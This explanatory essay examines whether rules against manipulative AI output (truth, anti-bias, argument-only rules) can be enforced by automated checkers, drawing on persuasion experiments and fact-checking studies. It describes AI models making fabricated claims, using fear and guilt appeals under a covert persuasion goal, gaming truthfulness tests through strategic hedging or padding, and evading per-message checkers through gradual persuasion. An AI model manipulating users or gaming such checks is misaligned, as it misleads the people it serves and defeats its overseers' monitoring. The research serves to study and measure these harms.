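# Can rules on how AI systems may influence people be checked by machine?

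## What are output-level influence rules, and why were they thought checkable?

An output-level influence rule governs what an AI system's messages may contain, whatever their effect on the reader. "State nothing false" is an example. An effect-based rule instead limits what a message may do to a person's beliefs, choices or reasoning. Chatbots now advise people on money, health and politics, and both kinds of rule address the worry that a system that talks to millions of people could steer them by underhand means, whether or not anyone at the company intends it.

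Output-level and effect-based rules differ in what an inspector has to know. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) quotes an effect-based rule, a draft European Union ban from 2023. The ban covered manipulative techniques that have the aim or effect of impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, so that the person decides differently than they otherwise would have and significant harm follows or probably will. To apply it, an inspector must compare the reader's decision with the one the same reader would have made without the message, which nobody observes. An experimenter can estimate the average shift by sending a message to half of a large group, but before the message goes out, an inspector can only predict its effect on a particular person.

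An inspector can check an output-level rule by reading only the text, without a prediction of this kind. AI systems produce far more text than people can read, so the inspector is usually a learned model too. A *checker* is any procedure that decides whether a message obeys a rule, and the *writer* is the AI system whose messages it inspects.

### Three rules and their published wording

Three output-level rules recur in the documents that companies and researchers have published:

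1. State only truths (the truth rule).
2. Do not appeal to biases, fear or pressure (the bias rule).
3. Persuade only by argument (the argument rule).

Each rule has variants. *Truthful AI* proposes a softer truth rule that bans "negligent falsehoods", which are statements unacceptably likely to be false where the system could feasibly have recognised this. Some researchers turn the bias rule into a checklist of manipulative cues, such as false urgency or an appeal to guilt. One such checklist has eight cues.

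The rules overlap less than they seem to. A writer could obey the truth rule and still manipulate, because, as El-Sayed and colleagues point out, someone can play on a person's emotions without creating a false belief. The bias rule forbids a list of moves, so it doesn't cover a trick that nobody has listed. The argument rule does, because it forbids everything except a list of permitted moves, but this also excludes a good deal that is harmless, such as a word of encouragement.

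El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, define manipulative output by three conditions. The system must produce and communicate it in a way likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their behaviours, beliefs or preferences. The output must work "by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information", and must do so in ways "likely to subvert or degrade" the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making. Rationally persuasive output meets the first condition but works through "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence".

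All three rules are recognisable in this pair of definitions, but the definition of manipulation is not purely output-level. Two of its three clauses use the word "likely", both times about an effect on a reader. A checker that sees only the text can apply at most the middle clause, and even that may depend on whose bias the message exploits. El-Sayed and colleagues call the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client's body. An output-level rule settles this mixed case by stipulation, since a single forbidden sentence breaks the rule.

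Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, contains versions of all three rules in its section on honesty. Under these rules, Claude "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true" and does not try to convince people with "persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases". It also "relies only on legitimate epistemic actions", such as sharing evidence, providing demonstrations, giving well-reasoned arguments, and "appealing to emotions or self-interest in ways that are accurate and relevant".

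Several details of this wording make a checker's job harder than the short versions suggest. The sincerity condition concerns what the model believes, so a checker can't test it by comparing a statement with the facts. Detecting frightening language is not enough either, because a frightening sentence about a real and relevant danger is acceptable. Anthropic also applies the honesty norms only to sincere assertions, which exclude a persuasive essay that the user asked for. The same paragraph can therefore break the rule in one conversation and comply with it in another. A separate clause forbids creating false impressions through "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis" and similar methods, so the checker must again consider what the reader comes to believe.

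OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. The version of October 29, 2026, which OpenAI introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and that facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The honesty value is a truth rule, while the agency value is closer to an effect-based rule, because whether somebody's ability to choose has grown is a fact about that person.

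The Spec's worked examples are more concrete. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one in which a user tells the model to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, and has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. In another example, a user who has called themselves a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should still give the arguments of both sides, unless the user has explicitly asked for a partisan view. This reflects a broader default of objectivity. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the model should not infer that someone wants a slanted answer merely from what it thinks they would like to hear.

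In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) promised not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which closely compares the old and new texts, reports that these "red line" principles are unchanged. They are promises about the company's conduct, and no one could test them by reading a single message. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI acknowledged that some of the Spec's public commitments "go beyond directly measurable model behavior".

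An invented message makes it easier to see where each rule applies. Suppose that an AI adviser writes to a saver:

> The index fund returned 8% last year; yours returned 5%. Most people your age have already switched. If you wait, you could lose your savings. So you should switch this week.

The truth rule applies to the two returns, the claim about what most people of the saver's age have done, and the warning, to the extent that a claim that something "could" happen can be false. The bias rule applies to the sentence about other people, which may be social pressure; the warning, which may be an appeal to fear; and the deadline in "this week". The argument rule applies to the whole message. The word "So" presents the last sentence as a conclusion, and a checker has to work out which of the other sentences are its premises and whether they support it. Under an effect-based rule, the inspector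 would instead examine whether the message had damaged the saver's decision.

### The case for inspecting text

The fund message is 31 words long. The company that runs the adviser can store it exactly as sent, and a regulator, a journalist or the saver's lawyer can read it a year later without access to the saver's mind or the model's inner workings. The company can also check the message before the saver sees it, whereas evidence of its effect arrives only afterwards. Inspectors who disagree about whether the message breaks a rule can point to the sentence in dispute, but they can't examine the saver's reasoning in the same way to settle whether the message subverted it.

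Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that clear rules "make violations easier to identify", and it said when announcing the document that specific rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable". It still prefers to cultivate judgment in most matters because it thinks rules fail to anticipate every situation. Anthropic does not include honesty among Claude's "hard constraints", the few absolute prohibitions, but wants it to function as something quite similar. An outside auditor who treats the honesty section as a set of absolute rules is therefore holding Claude to a stricter standard than Anthropic set.

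Researchers have tried such audits anyway. In *SpecEval* (2025), a judge model scored how well responses from 16 models by six developers followed statements in published behaviour documents. The main comparison used a provider's own model as both candidate and judge, against that provider's own document. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution as it then stood. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules, with lower scores on some key statements, including the one on avoiding political manipulation. Both models are long out of date, but a more lasting difficulty is that the percentages reflect the judge's mistakes as well as the candidate's conduct. Nobody can tell from the low score on political manipulation alone whether GPT-4.1 behaved worse there or whether that statement is harder to judge.

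Part of the appeal of output-level rules comes from how badly the alternative has fared. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed proposals for measuring manipulation along four axes and found trouble on each:

- Incentives: does influencing people raise the reward that the system receives in training? The answer depends on the entire training setup, and the causal diagrams that analysts draw of it are often ambiguous.
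- Intent: does the system plan its effect on the person? Some of the criteria in existing definitions are hard to establish without the system's goals and its model of the world, and a language model does not offer these for inspection.
- Covertness: how far is the person unaware of the attempt? Asking them does not settle it, because people may be mistaken about how the system works, and the question itself may prompt a yes.
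- Harm: is the person worse off than they would have been? The obvious baseline is the person's state before the conversation, but people change anyway, and many changes are good ones, such as learning the news.

Carroll and colleagues also describe a 2021 definition by Kenton and colleagues that omits intent and uses bypassed deliberation, faulty mental states and repercussions as criteria. It is so broad that it may count a story that plays on the emotions as harmful. They conclude that there is "no broadly accepted methodology" for demonstrating manipulation, even for people with internal access to the model.

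None of the four axes can be read from the 31 words of the fund message. A defender of output-level rules could therefore argue that we should stop trying to measure manipulation and instead forbid the things that manipulators write. That seems reasonable, but if nobody can reliably demonstrate manipulation, nobody can show that messages which obey the rules are free of it either. Messages that obey the rules can also lead to harm. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a person who is persuaded by sound reasons to serve a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Checking a message against an output-level rule establishes facts only about its text, and any claim about its readers needs separate evidence.

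### Three senses of "checkable"

People who call a rule checkable can mean quite different things by it.

In the strictest sense, a rule is checkable if a mechanical procedure can return the correct verdict for every message. "No message may exceed 200 words" is checkable in this sense. The truth, bias and argument rules are not, at least as their proposers have worded them, because nobody has a procedure that settles what is true or what exploits a bias. A developer can replace such a rule with a substitute that a program can decide, such as a list of banned phrases, but it is then an open question whether the substitute matches the original rule.

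In a weaker sense, a rule is checkable if independent judges, given the same message and the same rule, reach the same verdict. Their agreement depends as much on the rule's wording as on the judges, and it does not make the verdict correct, since judges can share a mistake. Worked examples help judges agree, though perhaps only on easy cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have "overdetermined answers" and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

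In the third sense, a rule is checkable if an auditor can estimate how often the writer breaks it and state the margin of error, without having to trust any single verdict. This sense matters most for a company's claim about its own product. Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI concedes its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec, so the useful question is how often they depart from it. To know the margin of error, the auditor must count the checker's mistakes against ground truth, the verdicts the auditor treats as correct. For rules like these, ground truth usually comes from human judges, so estimation depends on the judges agreeing. If they split evenly over the fund message, the auditor cannot tell whether a checker got it right.

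In any of these senses, a claim can cover one message ("this message obeys the rule") or every message a system could write ("this system never breaks the rule"). With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are more than 10^145 possible sequences of just 31 pieces. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the rest are still too many for anyone to read. The argument that a message is finite, recorded and open to third parties therefore supports only the claim about one message. Sampling the system's messages gives an estimate of how often it breaks the rule, but can't show that it never does.

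A company can have a checker approve each message before anyone reads it, instead of certifying the AI system that writes the messages. Much of the promise of output-level rules depends on this arrangement, which is only as reliable as the checker. The checker also judges each message separately. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that persuasion in long interactions can happen in small, sometimes unnoticeable steps, so a checker could approve every message in a campaign that it would have blocked as a single text.

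### Counting a checker's errors

Suppose a checker inspects 100 messages, and 10 of them break the rule according to the ground truth. That share, 10%, is the base rate.

| | Breaks the rule | Obeys the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Checker passes it | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of rule-breaking messages that the checker flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of compliant messages that it passes, here 81 of 90, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that break the rule, here 8 of 17, or 47%. So more than half of its flags are wrong, although it classifies 89 of the 100 messages correctly. Overall accuracy is a poor measure in this case because passing every message would be correct for 90 of them.

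Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but only 1 message in 100 breaks the rule. Among 1,000 messages, the checker now flags 8 of the 10 violations and 99 of the 990 compliant messages. Its precision falls to about 7% because there are many more compliant messages to flag wrongly.

All of these figures depend on somebody having sorted the messages correctly into the two columns. Inter-rater agreement measures how far independent judges give the same label beyond chance. Suppose two people label the 100 messages and each marks 10 as violations, with 5 in common. They agree on 90 messages, but two people who each marked 10 at random would agree on about 82. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure, corrects for this chance agreement. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreements to those expected by chance, so full agreement gives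 1 and chance-level agreement gives about 0. Here there are 10 observed disagreements and about 18 expected, so alpha is a little under 0.45. At that level the table depends heavily on who the judge is, because each judge considers half of the other's violations acceptable.

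## Can a machine establish that a statement is true?

A machine can establish that some statements are true. For example, a program with access to a fund's published accounts can confirm what the fund returned last year. But the truth rule applies to every factual claim in a message, and a persuasive message can also include claims that can't be checked against any accounts.

A truth checker typically works in four steps. It splits the message into separate claims, works out what each claim means in context, retrieves evidence, and gives a verdict on each claim. Two early systems made this pattern familiar. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) broke machine-written biographies into short "atomic facts" and looked each one up in Wikipedia. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a checker called SAFE, which rewrites each fact to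 make sense on its own and then sends a series of queries to Google Search. SAFE gave the same label as human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. When Wei and colleagues re-examined 100 of the disagreements, they judged SAFE correct in 76. The models behind those figures are long out of date, but the four steps are still in use.

### Four steps on two sentences

The invented adviser's message to the saver began: "The index fund returned 8% last year; yours returned 5%. Most people your age have already switched."

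A splitter should find three claims here: the index fund returned 8% last year, the saver's fund returned 5% last year, and most people of the saver's age have switched. It has to add "last year" to the claim about the saver's fund, where the adviser left it out. If it misses a claim, the later steps can't catch the omission, because they work only from the splitter's list. The splitter can also lose what the sentences convey together. A saver who sees the two returns side by side will take them to be comparable, and may well assume that the gap will continue. The adviser wrote neither of those things, so the list will probably omit both.

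Next, each claim needs a definite meaning. Funds can quote returns before or after fees, with or without dividends, and for a calendar year or the latest twelve months. Suppose the index fund earned 8% before fees and the saver's fund earned 5% after them. A checker that accepts any reasonable reading that makes a claim true will pass both figures, although the comparison is unfair. The claim about other people is vaguer. "Your age" could mean 43 or anywhere in one's forties, the people could be the adviser's customers or everyone in the country with savings, and "switched" doesn't specify what they switched from.

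Evidence about the index fund is easy to retrieve, provided the checker finds the right version of the fund and the right year. The saver's own return may depend on when they paid money in, in which case the evidence is in a private account that the checker may not have permission to open. There may be no figure anywhere for the claim about people of the saver's age. A search will still produce something, such as a news article on the growing popularity of index funds, and the checker has to recognize that the article doesn't address the claim.

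Checking a statement by searching the web also tends to favor claims that are repeated often. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, point out that a language model's answers reflect a rough consensus among public sources, with no external validation. A checker that relies on the same sources has the same weakness, so a wrong figure that fifty finance blogs have copied from each other looks well supported.

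The checker must then compare the claim with the evidence. If the accounts give 7.6%, it has to decide whether "8%" is a rounding or an error. A survey showing that 52% of people in their forties own some index fund doesn't show that they switched to one. If the search finds nothing useful, the checker has to choose between calling the claim false, calling it unsupported, and giving no verdict.

Mistakes accumulate over the four steps. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the checker gets all four steps right for a single claim 81% of the time (0.95⁴), and for all three claims about 54% of the time. A real pipeline could do better, because its errors aren't independent and a wrong step sometimes leads to the right verdict by luck. But accuracy measured on the verdict step alone, using claims that somebody has already split and matched with evidence, can make the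 whole pipeline look much better than it is.

### The scheme in *Truthful AI*

The steps do not specify what the verdict should be measured against. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a detailed answer in *Truthful AI* (2021). They prefer truthfulness to honesty as the standard, partly to avoid having to establish what an AI system believes. They also worry that a test of honesty would encourage "strategic delusion", where a system comes to believe a falsehood it gains from and so passes the test.

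Applying Evans and colleagues' ban on negligent falsehoods requires judging whether a statement is too likely to be false and whether an AI system could feasibly have known that. They call the procedure for making the first judgement the ground truth process. It could rely on a panel of experts, a decentralised crowd like Wikipedia's, a prediction market, AI systems, or a mixture. The acceptable risk of falsehood depends on how confident and precise the statement was, so a vague "around 2pm" gets some leeway.

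The feasibility requirement protects a writer that had good reason for its mistake. Suppose the index fund published a return of 8% on Monday and corrected it to 6% on Thursday. The adviser's message on Tuesday quoting the 8% figure was false but not negligent, and a checker that compares old messages with today's records would wrongly flag it.

Evans and colleagues suggest two ways to establish negligence. Evaluators could test other AI systems in the same situation. If a sales system claims that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light when they block only one type, UVB, and nearly all comparable systems would have been more accurate or admitted ignorance, the claim was negligent. This comparison fails if every system in the market has the same incentive to exaggerate. Alternatively, the evaluators could score each statement's accuracy from 0 to 1 and train a benchmark group of AI systems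 to approximate their scores. A statement would count as negligent if both the evaluators' score and the benchmark's fell below a set threshold. Neither method takes into account how capable the system that made the statement was, because a company could then escape blame by deploying a weak system.

For an ambiguous statement, the score is a weighted sum over its possible readings:

$$\text{score} = p_1a_1 + p_2a_2 + \dots + p_na_n$$

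Here *p* is the probability that a listener would take a given reading and *a* is the accuracy of that reading. *Truthful AI* gives the example of the statement that Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world, which is true of height but not of volume. Whether a statement complies can depend on the probabilities, as the adviser's fund shows. Suppose the fund returned 8% before fees but much less after them, so the before-fees reading scores 1 and the after-fees reading scores 0.2. If 70% of savers would understand the figure as before fees, the sentence scores 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76. If only 30% would, it scores 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.44. With a threshold of 0.5, the same sentence about the same fund complies in the first case and fails in the second.

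This complicates the idea that an inspector can apply an output-level rule without predicting how anyone will react. The weights are facts about readers, so a checker that uses them needs a model of how its audience reads. Evans and colleagues choose them deliberately, because the standard is meant to prevent listeners from being deceived. The checker must still make a prediction, though a more modest one than whether a message will damage someone's decision.

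Evaluators may be unable to settle claims on which informed people disagree, such as how minimum wage laws affect employment. Evans and colleagues would let evaluators penalise an unqualified assertion that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment, but not a suitably tentative version that mentions the disagreement. They would also permit almost any opinion with the right caveats, even that the Earth is flat, because a mistaken consensus can only be corrected if someone is free to challenge it.

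Evans and colleagues also want evaluators to understand any important topic at least as well as the systems they judge. Otherwise, a system may make claims that the evaluators can't verify. Penalising those claims would deprive users of the system's superior knowledge, and assuming they are correct would let the system lie freely. In 2021, they wrote that a group of human experts could outperform AI on almost all questions, but that this would eventually stop being true. On a growing number of topics, it is no longer safe to assume that the experts would do better.

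One remedy Evans and colleagues propose is to let AI systems do the evaluating. An ensemble of AI evaluators built independently by different developers should cancel out the biases peculiar to each, though not the mistakes they all share. They also propose training an evaluator to imitate a human helped by many copies of the previous evaluator, and repeating this as systems improve. They present both ideas as research directions, and say it is very unclear whether a system trained to answer truthfully where people can check would stay truthful where they can't.

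Expert panels can't review every chatbot message, so the proposal has tiers of review. Cheap software screens anything mildly suspicious. Uncertain cases go to progressively more thorough investigations, up to juries or expert panels that publish their reasons. Developers would optimise the lower tiers to predict what the top tier would decide. A learned checker would therefore estimate what a slower, better-resourced group of people would conclude. Its verdicts would be no more reliable than theirs, and it wouldn't establish that a statement is true.

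### Who controls the verdicts

So it matters who controls the evaluating body. Evans and colleagues raise this concern themselves, citing Orwell's Ministry of Truth. In a politicised field, someone with influence could appoint sympathetic judges, human or artificial. The original bias could then outlive the people who introduced it, because the judges' verdicts become precedents or because the body relies on AI systems it has already judged truthful. Incompetence could have a similar result.

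Their reply is partly that some norms about AI truthfulness will develop in any case, so it is better to think about them early. They also propose safeguards:

- AI systems may voice almost any opinion with a suitable caveat, and a ban on an opinion regardless of caveats is a warning sign.
- The evaluators rest their verdicts on external evidence rather than precedent, and revise them when the evidence changes.
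- Certification of systems and adjudication of complaints go to separate bodies, or to decentralised ones that are harder to capture.

They concede that having more bodies also raises the chance that somebody captures at least one.

These precautions seem sensible for an institution that works like a court, where outsiders can see who the judges are and read their reasons. They are less adequate for an automated checker, because whoever picks the websites it may search, or labels its training examples, can bias thousands of verdicts without publicly overruling anyone. A company could publish its source list and labels, and an auditor should insist on it, but people would still disagree about which sources deserve trust. Wachter and colleagues favour a legal duty on providers to align their models with truth through open and democratic processes. However, they say that eliminating false output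 before deployment would require "some exhaustive and widely accepted body of truth", and they doubt that anyone could create one.

### What the evidence can settle

How much this matters depends on the kind of claim. The main differences are in what a checker can compare the claim with.

| Kind of claim | Example | Available comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Records and statistics | The index fund returned 8% last year | A document or dataset, once the terms have a fixed meaning |
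| Forecasts | The index fund will return 8% next year | Past frequencies now, the outcome later |
| Contested causal claims | A high minimum wage does not reduce employment | Studies and experts that disagree |
| Claims beyond the evaluators' knowledge | A scientific claim from a system that understands the field better than they do | Perhaps nothing independent of the system |

Statements that can be compared with a record are the easiest to check, although the saver's 5% shows that a checker can't always get the record. Records can also help with disputed subjects. A checker can't settle what the minimum wage does, for example, but it can confirm how economists answered a survey about it. Evans and colleagues imagine a system that makes only claims about what is on record and behaves like a knowledgeable journalist. They admit that it could cherry-pick evidence, and they rely on the user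 to ask follow-up questions.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was reasonable, since a reasonable forecast can turn out wrong and a reckless one can turn out right. Evaluators can make their own estimate, as they might use past years to estimate the weather on a given day next year. Over many forecasts, they can also test calibration, meaning whether events that a system calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. But a well-calibrated system can still lie. Evans and colleagues describe a system that assigns 90% to nine clearly true statements and to one clearly false one. The system is perfectly calibrated, yet it badly misleads listeners about the false statement. An adviser could use this method to lie about a product it is selling and remain calibrated.

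The adviser's warning that the saver "could" lose their savings is harder to test than any of these, because it contains no probability.

Evaluators can sometimes check a claim even when the system making it knows more than they do, because some results are hard to find but easier to verify. Evans and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and whose individual predictions scientists can test in the laboratory. Checking is harder when no proof or experiment is practical and evaluators have to judge the reasoning themselves.

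### How well checkers have done

Even where evidence exists, the labels that researchers use to score checkers contain errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports an inspection of 1,749 labelled claims from fact-verification benchmarks. Model judges first flagged claims as suspicious when a verifier's reasoning seemed complete, coherent and faithful. Five of the researchers then examined 344 examples by hand and found 117 mislabelled and 159 ambiguous.

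Together those make up about 16% of the collection, and the true share may be higher because nobody inspected 1,405 of the examples by hand. A verifier that was always right would lose almost 7 percentage points for contradicting wrong labels. Its score on a further 9% of the examples would depend on which defensible answer the annotator chose. A lead of two or three points on such a benchmark is therefore very weak evidence that one verifier is better than another, and a score close to 100% would suggest that the verifier had learned the annotators' mistakes.

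The inspectors agreed with each other on only 52.4% of the cases. This is raw agreement on examples already selected as doubtful, so it overstates how disputable ordinary claims are. Still, agreement this low is a poor basis for ground truth in the cases that a company and its critics are most likely to argue about.

The largest application of automated fact-checking to persuasive AI is in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, the researchers had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a brief justification and links to any sources. The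 mean score was 77. The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, which is a generous threshold for a truth rule, and 81% of the claims met it.

To validate the model's scores, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to rate 198 messages. The correlation between the fact-checkers' average accuracy score for each message and the model's score was 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 to 0.88. The correlation for the number of checkable claims in a message was 0.87.

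This is good evidence that the automatic scores track professional judgement, and few studies of persuasion offer as much. But it doesn't give the error rates that an auditor needs. A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it would be just as high if the model had scored every message 15 points too high. The comparison also used averages for whole messages, and a checker can get the average right while misjudging individual claims. The 198 messages were evenly spread from very inaccurate to very accurate, which makes a high correlation easier to get than with ordinary messages, most of which are fairly accurate. All 198 came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a close relative of the checker, and nobody validated the scores on messages from GPT-4.5 or Grok-3.

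The two professionals also differed, with a correlation of only about 0.67 between their accuracy scores. The model's scores had a correlation of about 0.84 with one professional's and 0.69 with the other's, so an auditor who hired only one of them would have formed quite a different opinion of the model depending on which one they hired. Even the professionals' counts of the checkable claims in a message had a correlation of only about 0.78.

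These weaknesses matter less for comparing groups of messages, which was Hackenburg and colleagues' main aim, as long as the checker is about equally good on each group. The differences they found were large. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to pack its arguments with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims counted as accurate, against 78% under other instructions. In conversations that combined the most persuasive settings, the models made an average of 22.5 checkable claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in a typical conversation.

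A truth checker would have had many false claims to catch there, but catching them probably wouldn't have made the models less persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, its share of accurate claims fell by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. People seem to have responded to the amount of information, whether or not it was true.

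The share of accurate claims is also an easy measure of compliance to manipulate. Evans and colleagues warn that if evaluators divide falsehoods by the total number of claims, a developer can improve the result by adding obviously true ones, such as having the adviser mention that a year has twelve months. Evans and colleagues suggest combining several measures and giving severe falsehoods extra weight, so that many harmless truths can't outweigh a clear lie.

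### What a cautious checker leaves unchecked

A defender of the truth rule can answer many of these objections by narrowing the checker's task. The checker could judge only claims with good evidence and abstain on the rest, or it could require the writer to hedge any claim the evidence doesn't settle.

Abstention improves the remaining verdicts but leaves more statements unchecked, and in the fund message the unchecked words are the ones that put pressure on the saver. A checker that relies only on records can rule on the two returns, which take up 10 of the 31 words, assuming it has access to the saver's account. It abstains on what people of the saver's age have done, unless it finds a suitable survey, and on the warning about lost savings. Judging whether the advice to switch follows from the rest is outside a truth checker's task.

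The company then has to decide what to do with unsettled claims. Suppose a checker can settle 80% of claims and each message contains five. If the company blocks every message with an unsettled claim, and claims are independent, only about a third of its messages get through (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If it lets unsettled claims pass, a fifth of all claims reach readers unchecked, and the company can say only that its checker found no falsehoods in the other four fifths. Conformal filtering, a statistical method, avoids this choice by deleting the least certain claims and sending the rest. But removing qualifications or context may make a message misleading in a new way.

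Hedging changes the tone of a claim but leaves the claim in the message. The adviser could write: "It seems to me that most people your age have already switched, though I have no figures." An evaluator who follows *Truthful AI* would find little to object to, yet the saver would still get the message that they are falling behind their peers. *Truthful AI* acknowledges that tentative wording may not protect some users from highly skilled deception, and suggests that a stricter standard could require a system to state the consensus view whenever it says something different. That would help with claims about the shape of the Earth, but there is no consensus view on how many people of the saver's age have switched funds.

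A checker can easily confirm that a hedge is present. Confirming that the hedge is strong enough requires a rough estimate of how likely the claim is to be true, which the checker couldn't work out to begin with. Because expressing less confidence always makes a statement less likely to count as negligent under this standard, the safe course for a writer is to hedge everything. Evans and colleagues expect users to find constant caveats irritating and to prefer systems that avoid them. That may restrain a general assistant, but an adviser that earns money when people switch funds has to hedge only the sentences that persuade them to switch.

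Some persuasion also contains almost no checkable claims. Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 claims from 668,823 messages, so at least 30% of the messages contained none. Their accuracy averages exclude conversations without any checkable claims. One of their instructions, based on a technique called deep canvassing, told the model to draw out and listen to the person's views before offering arguments. Conversations under this instruction averaged between 0.9 and 2.5 checkable claims, depending on the experiment. These conversations were less persuasive than those in which the model was simply told to be as persuasive as it could, but Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that they still moved people's opinions by almost 7 points on a 100-point scale.

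## Can a machine recognise an appeal to fear, bias or social pressure without a model of the audience?

A chatbot that mostly listens can shift people's opinions while making almost no factual claims, so a truth checker has little to examine. The bias rule should cover more of such a conversation, because a checker can look for appeals to guilt, fear and social pressure in sentences that state no facts. Current checkers detect blatant appeals well but do much worse on borderline messages, where people also often disagree about whether there is an appeal.

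### Eight cues and a judge

The most detailed evidence comes from nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, described in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). Some participants discussed public policy, personal finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while a control group read one-sided flip cards. The model always had a covert goal, such as persuading the person to oppose a policy. In the "explicit steering" condition, the researchers also told it to use specific manipulative cues. In the "non-explicit" condition, they instead told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

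Outside experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics helped the researchers select eight cues from El-Sayed and colleagues' earlier taxonomy. The researchers prompted a language model, which they call a judge, with a few labelled examples to decide whether each of the tested model's responses contained each cue. They applied the judge only to the public-policy conversations, because they had validated it only on that subject.

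The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and "othering and maligning" (attributing bad qualities to an out-group) were the most common. These rates count every response the judge flagged, including those it flagged by mistake. The 8.8% rate is probably more relevant to ordinary products, because a company could easily give a sales assistant a goal without asking it to manipulate anyone.

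The researchers also generated conversations in which a second language model played the participant. The rates were higher, at 64.5% and 22.3%, but when the model was told only to help the simulated participant decide, the judge flagged a cue in just 1.9% of responses. Even if all of those flags were mistakes, the judge's false alarm rate on these responses would be only about 2%. That is reassuring, but it may not hold in real conversations.

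### Why the judge scored 95% and 57%

Akbulut and colleagues validated the judge on two sets of messages and got very different results.

The first set contained clear positive and negative examples of each cue. Between two and five university professors who study manipulation, deception, persuasion or influence labelled each example. The judge had 94.8% accuracy, 92.8% precision and 93.8% recall. If those figures pool all eight cues, about 39% of the examples contained the cue and the judge's specificity was about 95%. These results are good evidence that the judge can apply the definitions when the answer is obvious.

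They then built a "challenge set" by taking, for each cue, up to 100 responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. The set contained many cues and borderline cases but no obvious negatives. An updated version of the judge relabelled the responses, and two people labelled each one using written definitions and examples. Against the human labels, the judge had an accuracy of 57.3% and a precision of 69.9%.

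Most messages in an ordinary conversation are obvious negatives, and leaving them out of a test lowers accuracy a great deal, so these results shouldn't be read as the same test at two levels of difficulty. Suppose a checker is right about 57 of 100 borderline messages. If it also correctly passes 900 messages that nobody would suspect, its accuracy becomes 95.7%, although the checker hasn't changed. The 57.3% result therefore doesn't mean that the judge gets 43% of everyday messages wrong, and the 94.8% result gives little idea of how it handles a message that somebody has complained about.

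The two sets also had different labellers, professors for the clear cases and apparently laypeople for the challenge set. If the earlier judge missed a subtle appeal to guilt, the message could not enter the challenge set through that judge's flags, so the set can't show how many subtle cues both versions miss.

Akbulut and colleagues report no recall for the challenge set, but the judge's accuracy and precision imply that it was at most 76%, assuming again that the figures pool all the cues. Out of every 100 responses, the judge classified 57 correctly. Since 69.9% of its flags were correct, it can have flagged at most about 82 responses, 57 correctly and 25 wrongly. In that case, it was wrong about all 18 responses it passed. If it flagged fewer than 82, it missed even more. So the judge passed many messages in which the human labellers saw a cue, as well as raising too many false alarms.

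### Experts who agree with nobody

The human labellers may have been wrong, though. When experts reviewed a small number of messages from the challenge set, their agreement with the judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.15. Their agreement with the laypeople was -0.046, very slightly worse than chance.

Alpha is low partly because the researchers removed the obvious negatives, on which everyone would have agreed and which would have raised alpha most. When most messages get the same label, two people will often agree by chance. If each finds the cue in 80 of 100 borderline messages, they would agree on about 68 by chance, so agreeing on 70 gives an alpha below 0.1.

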